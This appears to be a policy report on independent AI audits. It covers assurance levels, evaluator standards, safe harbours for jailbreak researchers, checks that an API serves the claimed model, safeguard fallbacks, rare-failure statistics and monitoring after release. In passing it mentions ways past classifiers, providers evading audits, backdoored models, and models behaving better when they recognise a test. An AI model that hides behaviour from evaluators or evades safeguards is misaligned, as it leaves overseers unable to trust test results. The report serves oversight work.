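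A lawsuit is a slow and unreliable way to inform the public. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before much evidence comes out. Lawyers also look for evidence that helps prove their case, which may not answer a safety researcher's questions. They would need technical experts to interpret millions of lines of agent transcripts, and many of the best-qualified experts work for evaluators that depend on OpenAI for access.

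The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. A court order could therefore matter more than the penalties.

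No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

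### Four levels of assurance

A law that requires an audit also has to specify how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit supports. Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only evaluators' access.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
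| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, chain of thought, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
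| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

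At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyber attacks. Readers can infer little from this about other models or the company as a whole, and the finding soon goes out of date.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks that the audited model is the one people use, and interviews staff to find out whether they follow written policies. It could confirm, for example, that the developer followed its approval process for a particular release. The auditor still assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that the developer isn't actively deceiving it.

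At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate anything and follows major decisions as they happen. Its funding must come from outside the company it audits. AAL-4 is for cases where AAL-3 isn't enough, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect hardware and records, assuming that a well-resourced company might be trying to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be practical by the middle of the year. If serious investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if these recommendations became requirements. The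 cost estimates are also very uncertain. Still, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, so the price of an AAL-2 audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### AEF-1 and a worked example

The assurance levels describe how much an audit can prove, while AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Evaluators must at least be free to send a model any queries they choose, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. Their methods must be transparent. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to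 disclose conflicts of interest.

METR's eleven-week assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows how the two standards work in practice. The ratings below are judgements based on the public record.

| AEF-1 condition | What happened | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Training records, results for unreleased models, internal papers and about 15 interviews; Anthropic withheld some information | Mostly |
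| Computing power | Free tokens from Anthropic | Probably |
| Time | Eleven weeks | Yes |
| Control over the work | METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power | Partly |
| Transparent methods | METR explained its main public estimate, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data | Partly |
| Payment and conflicts | No fee; METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic | Yes |

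On the assurance scale, the assessment was close to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal records. But an AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, and the redacted public account doesn't show whether METR did. METR examined only one question, so even a full AAL-2 rating wouldn't have covered Anthropic's security or its protection against biological misuse. METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 fits AAL-1 much more clearly.

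The example shows a weakness in using either standard as a simple pass mark. METR had far better evidence than an API test could provide, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. If a law required only a certain assurance level, auditors might be well informed but publish reports the public can't evaluate, unless the law also gave a regulator the full version.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

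Many people test models without an agreement with the developer. A researcher who looks for jailbreaks behaves much like an attacker, so the developer may close their account or threaten legal action. Adan and colleagues note that this risk led Longpre and colleagues to call in 2024 for a safe harbour for such researchers.

In the legal part of the proposal, developers promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and report flaws responsibly. In the technical part, they promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for breaking the usual rules on use. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues.

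Criminals might pose as researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Developers could reduce this risk by having a university or another trusted body register researchers, though that would exclude some capable people who work alone. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours only for researchers who follow established good practice, and they want governments as well as developers to provide these protections. A developer's promise not to sue doesn't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another company from suing if a test damages that company's systems.

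A safe harbour would mainly help more people find flaws in publicly available products, including people whom no developer would choose as an evaluator. It wouldn't give them access to chain of thought, training records or unreleased models. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but that does little for someone who could lose their account while looking for one.

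### Few organisations and countries can evaluate at all

Access rights are useful only to people with the skills and equipment to use them. Adan and colleagues examined what ten national and regional institutes did in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models.

For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute designed new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. The published documents don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests, which suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries did. The documents also don't show whether either country chose a smaller role.

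This division of work can affect the results. In the same 2025 test, the software that scored the answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had no control over the software. The people most likely to notice the software's mistakes therefore had little power to fix them, although the records aren't enough to prove that this made the scoring less reliable.

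Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Eight had African evaluators who carried out empirical tests, and none of the eight documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions for those evaluators. Only two projects achieved high independence, and in both, African teams controlled the design and the computing resources. A lack of hardware doesn't always explain the lower independence of the others. One fetal ultrasound study used a single consumer graphics card, but African staff collected the images while researchers elsewhere designed the test and did the analysis. Twelve projects are too few for firm statistics, and many academic evaluations in rich countries would probably fail AEF-1 too.

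### Objections to mandatory audits

Third Way, a policy organisation, wants an independent evaluation to determine whether a model is safe before its developer can release it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that one proposed framework of this kind has a basic problem because evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, self-improvement, or even cyber and biological capability. Under the framework, CAISI would develop these methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to evaluate.

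This objection is strong against a law that requires auditors to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against one that requires them to check facts. An auditor doesn't need a settled theory of AI risk to check whether a developer ran the tests in its own framework, reported the results accurately, and fixed the problems it said it had fixed.

Fact-checking could become a formality, however, because a developer would learn which documents the auditor asks for and keep those in order. A developer with a weak framework could also pass simply by following it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and expand an audit when they find something suspicious. They would also have an audit's conclusions expire when the model or its safeguards change materially, which matters for Illinois because a developer could release several new models between annual audits. None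 of these measures would strengthen a weak framework, so the law needs minimum standards as well as auditors.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies they assess. Companies in other industries have often chosen and paid their own auditors, and this has repeatedly caused problems. A law could have a public body assign the auditors and collect the fees, which would remove much of the commercial pressure on auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

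Rules about money can't fully solve this in such a small field. Of the people credited in Ziosi's report, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. Mandatory cooling-off periods would shrink the field further.

The shortage of people is the best argument for introducing audits gradually. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. The same study at six companies would take a little over three person-years, which existing organisations could manage. But a full audit would cover many more questions, some requiring specialists in biology, computer security or corporate governance. If a law required such audits immediately, developers might have to hire auditors who could do little more than read the documents they were given.

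A later start date and a guaranteed market give organisations the time and a reason to train people. Illinois's 2028 date is a reasonable compromise, provided the state uses the time to set standards and accredit auditors. California's 2030 date, since abandoned, would have left developers to assess their own work for another two years.

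## What a test says about the system people use

Evaluators usually report that a particular model, set up in a particular way, did or did not do something in their tests. Users of the product want to know whether it is safe today. They can infer this from a good test result only if the company serves the model that the evaluators tested, the rest of the product doesn't change the model's behaviour, the test was large enough to reveal rare failures, and nothing important has changed since.

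### The same model

Evaluators who test a model before release may be testing an unfinished version. In 2025 AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the outside findings on the snapshots and the final version, which helps show whether the findings apply to the released model but relies on the developer's own staff. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. xAI said it released the same version of Grok-4 that had gone through its last round of safety tests.

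The model can also change after release. To save money, a provider may store the model's weights less precisely (quantisation) or send some requests to a cheaper model. Providers also make mistakes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, but nobody detected them for weeks.

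Users have even less assurance when they get a model from someone other than its developer. Cloud companies host open-weight models, and resellers offer unofficial "shadow" access to closed ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of 24 shadow endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model). Eleven failed a check of whether they served the model they claimed to, so a safety test of the official model is of little use to those resellers' customers.

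### Comparing answers from outside

An outsider can check whether two endpoints serve the same model by comparing their answers. Single answers won't do, because a model usually gives a different answer each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore used a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. It works roughly like this:

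1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, each a short piece of Wikipedia text for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten continuations of each prompt from a trusted copy of the model (A) and ten from the endpoint under test (B).
3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The auditor combines the averages into one number:

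Difference = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

If endpoints A and B serve the same model, an answer from A should match one from B about as well as it matches another from A, so the difference should be close to zero. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

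Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). With ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

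Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of a closed model to compare with the public version, but they can use the model's earlier answers instead. An evaluator with pre-release access could save a few hundred answers and compare them with the public model's answers after launch. The developer would have to let the evaluator keep the saved answers, and both sets would have to be generated with the same settings.

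A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantised model into those of the original. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the quantised model, the two-sample test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider.

Two methods from 2026 address this problem. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask the endpoint for random numbers or strings. Models' answers aren't truly random, and each model has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. The auditor learns these biases from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, so the method can work on closed models. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires the claimed model's weights, which the auditor uses to calculate how unlikely each answer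 would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings shift this measure for all the answers together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

| Method | Share of requests swapped | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | All | Median 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30% | 85% on average, for pairs of models that the method could tell apart |
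| *API-TAIL* | 10% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests |

In one of the remaining settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. *API-TAIL* reports a detection rate of zero there, even with 400 requests. Mild quantisation is also hard to detect. None of the three methods compared in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could reliably identify 8-bit versions of two small models.

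A positive result can also be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same model, they found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. Such a result shows that two endpoints differ, but not whether either provider is dishonest or either endpoint is less safe. A dishonest provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can also avoid detection by answering them with the real model and using a cheaper one for everybody else.

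### What hardware can prove

A trusted execution environment, a secure enclave built into the processor, could give stronger evidence that users are getting the model that evaluators tested. The hardware can calculate a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into the enclave and sign it with a key built into the chip. If evaluators published the fingerprint of the model they tested, users could compare the two without seeing the weights.

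Running a model in a protected environment need not slow the service much. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics chip with 64 simultaneous requests. The protected environment reduced total output by about 3 per cent and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16 per cent. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so the slowdown could be different.

Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone independent would have to inspect the software, because a matching fingerprint proves little if the software is unknown. The provider would also have to agree to offer the check, and Cai and colleagues consider getting that agreement the main barrier.

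A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the model is safe, because a model with a backdoor has a valid fingerprint too. The proof covers only what the provider loads into the protected area, so if the filters, standing instructions and routing software run elsewhere, the provider can change them without affecting the proof.

### The product around the model

A test score for Claude Fable 5 can depend on the rest of the product as well as the model. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5. These block offensive hacking techniques and much of biology, and Anthropic can have its older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) software for running evaluations, has an option for this fallback. AISI gives the example of a hacking test in which Opus 4.8 takes over when the checks block Fable 5, so a single score can include answers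 from both models.

Suppose an evaluator sets 100 hacking tasks of similar difficulty. Fable 5 would solve 80 per cent of them with the checks off, Opus 4.8 would solve 50 per cent, and the checks block 60 of the 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the set-up can change the result:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Checks off | 80 |
| Checks on, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests | 62 |
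| Checks on, with blocked requests counted as failures | 32 |

A score of 80 overstates the help an ordinary user gets, but the lower scores understate what an attacker who has found a way past the checks can get. Even 80 could be too low if the product lets the model search the web, run code or remember earlier sessions and the test did not.

Evaluators need to know about these changes to choose the right set-up. At first, Anthropic altered Fable 5's answers without notice when it suspected distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that this could distort evaluations. Anthropic apologised in June and said it would visibly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. The researchers' concern was reasonable because an evaluator who sends thousands of systematic questions can look much like someone distilling the model.

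OpenAI also switches models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that requests to Codex that resemble risky security work may go to GPT-5.2. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a plan to notify affected users. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, users can turn automatic switching off, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. With switching off, a flagged message pauses the conversation, so an evaluator can at least see which requests the checks blocked.

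Two products can use the same model with different protections. OpenAI says its API safeguards are separate from the sandbox that contains Codex. It tells companies that build their own agents to review risky actions and limit access to files and networks. A reassuring test result for Codex therefore may not apply to another company's agent, even if both use the same model.

A model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it is given. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X received versions of Grok with altered system prompts. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Someone testing the same model through the API, with a different system prompt, could have missed all three.

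### Rare failures

Suppose evaluators run a system 300 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If people use the system a million times a day, that result is consistent with anything from zero to about 10,000 failures a day.

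A convenient approximation is that the upper bound equals three divided by the number of clean runs:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 1 |

To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, evaluators need about three million runs without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. Running this many tests may be affordable for short questions that a program can mark, but it isn't for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network had a median cost of $168 each, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

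The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but evaluators often repeat the same prompt, and a model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again. If 300 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated ten times, and every repetition of a prompt gives the same result, the evaluators have only 30 observations. The upper bound is then about 9.5 per cent, or 95,000 failures a day.

Test results predict how a system will behave in real use only if the test conditions resemble it. A million daily uses will include languages, long conversations and combinations of tools that the evaluators never thought of. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in real use.

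Attackers break both assumptions, because they search for prompts that cause failures and reuse the ones that work. If only one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can get past them nearly every time. Evaluators therefore can't put an upper limit on this risk by testing ordinary prompts, however many they run.

For accidental failures, evaluators can save effort by testing the situations in which they expect trouble. Suppose an agent attacks other systems only when its task is impossible, and one real task in 1,000 is impossible. If evaluators see no attacks in 3,000 runs with impossible tasks, the attack rate is below 0.1 per cent on those tasks and below one in a million across all use. Reaching the same bound by testing ordinary tasks would take a thousand times as many runs. But evaluators can learn how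 often real tasks are impossible only from the developer's usage records, and they may be wrong to assume that attacks happen only on impossible tasks.

### How quickly a result expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 after its launch show how this can happen. After Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. That figure applies to the reported technique, not to every variation an attacker might try. Anthropic also relaxed its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Results from a test done before these changes would therefore now be too pessimistic about one kind of attack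 and possibly too optimistic about some biology requests.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) measured how often endpoints change. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models.

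Chauvin and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't need log-probabilities, which most endpoints don't provide. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which one it favors. They found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One was a change that the hosting company Together AI had announced, replacing a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one twice the size. The two studies covered different endpoints with different methods, and neither rate necessarily applies to closed frontier models.

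A test result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Someone may find a better prompt or build better software around the model, and it may then be able to do a task by June that it failed in March. Claims that a model can't do something are the most likely to be overturned this way.

### Testing and monitoring after release

The simplest remedy is to test again after release, which requires no special access, though cost can be a problem. One volunteer project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 50 cents per endpoint for a year of hourly checks for changes. It can't show whether a change is dangerous, but evaluators could use it to decide when to repeat a more expensive test.

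Providers don't always help researchers who test their systems. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about changes they had detected in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. That September, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. This blocked the researchers' one-token requests on OpenRouter, but not on OpenAI's own API. The researchers don't know why OpenAI made the change.

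Evaluators can't repeat all their work every time something changes, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change quickly. The table lists suggested responses to some common changes.

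| Change | Work to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New weights or further training | Tests of capability, propensity and safeguards |
| Quantisation or a new hosting company | An identity check, then a sample of the original tests |
| New filter or system prompt | Safeguard tests and a sample of propensity tests |
| New tools, memory or permissions | Tests of the whole product |
| Better prompts or software around the model | Tests behind any claim that the model can't do something |
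| A published way past the safeguards | Safeguard tests, including variations on the method |

Outsiders will notice some of these changes, but the developer may be the only one who knows about a new filter threshold or a change in routing. A retesting rule therefore also needs to require the developer to tell the evaluator about such changes.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no evaluator thought to test for, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But they cover only what someone notices, and the 2025 faults in Claude's infrastructure took weeks to notice. California's reporting law also leaves out most incidents that cause no serious harm.

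Evaluators could fill part of this gap by searching usage logs for failures, measuring how often risky situations occur, and checking whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Some evaluators already get records of a developer's own testing and internal use, as METR and Apollo Research do from OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR, however, excludes customer data.

Privacy is a strong reason for that exclusion. People tell chatbots about their health, legal problems and employers, and businesses paste in confidential documents. Removing names often isn't enough, because the rest of a conversation can identify the person. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no logs. Evaluators ask for the same protection so that developers can't learn their test questions. The EU's code of practice bars developers from storing or analysing outside tests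 without permission.

A developer could instead run an evaluator's search on its own servers and return only totals, such as how many conversations in a month involved an attempt to bypass a filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Returning only totals protects customers much better than handing over transcripts, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the search properly, and totals are a poor way to discover kinds of failure nobody was looking for. Evaluators could read full transcripts from customers who agree to share them, but those customers may not be typical, and people who misuse the system are unlikely to volunteer.
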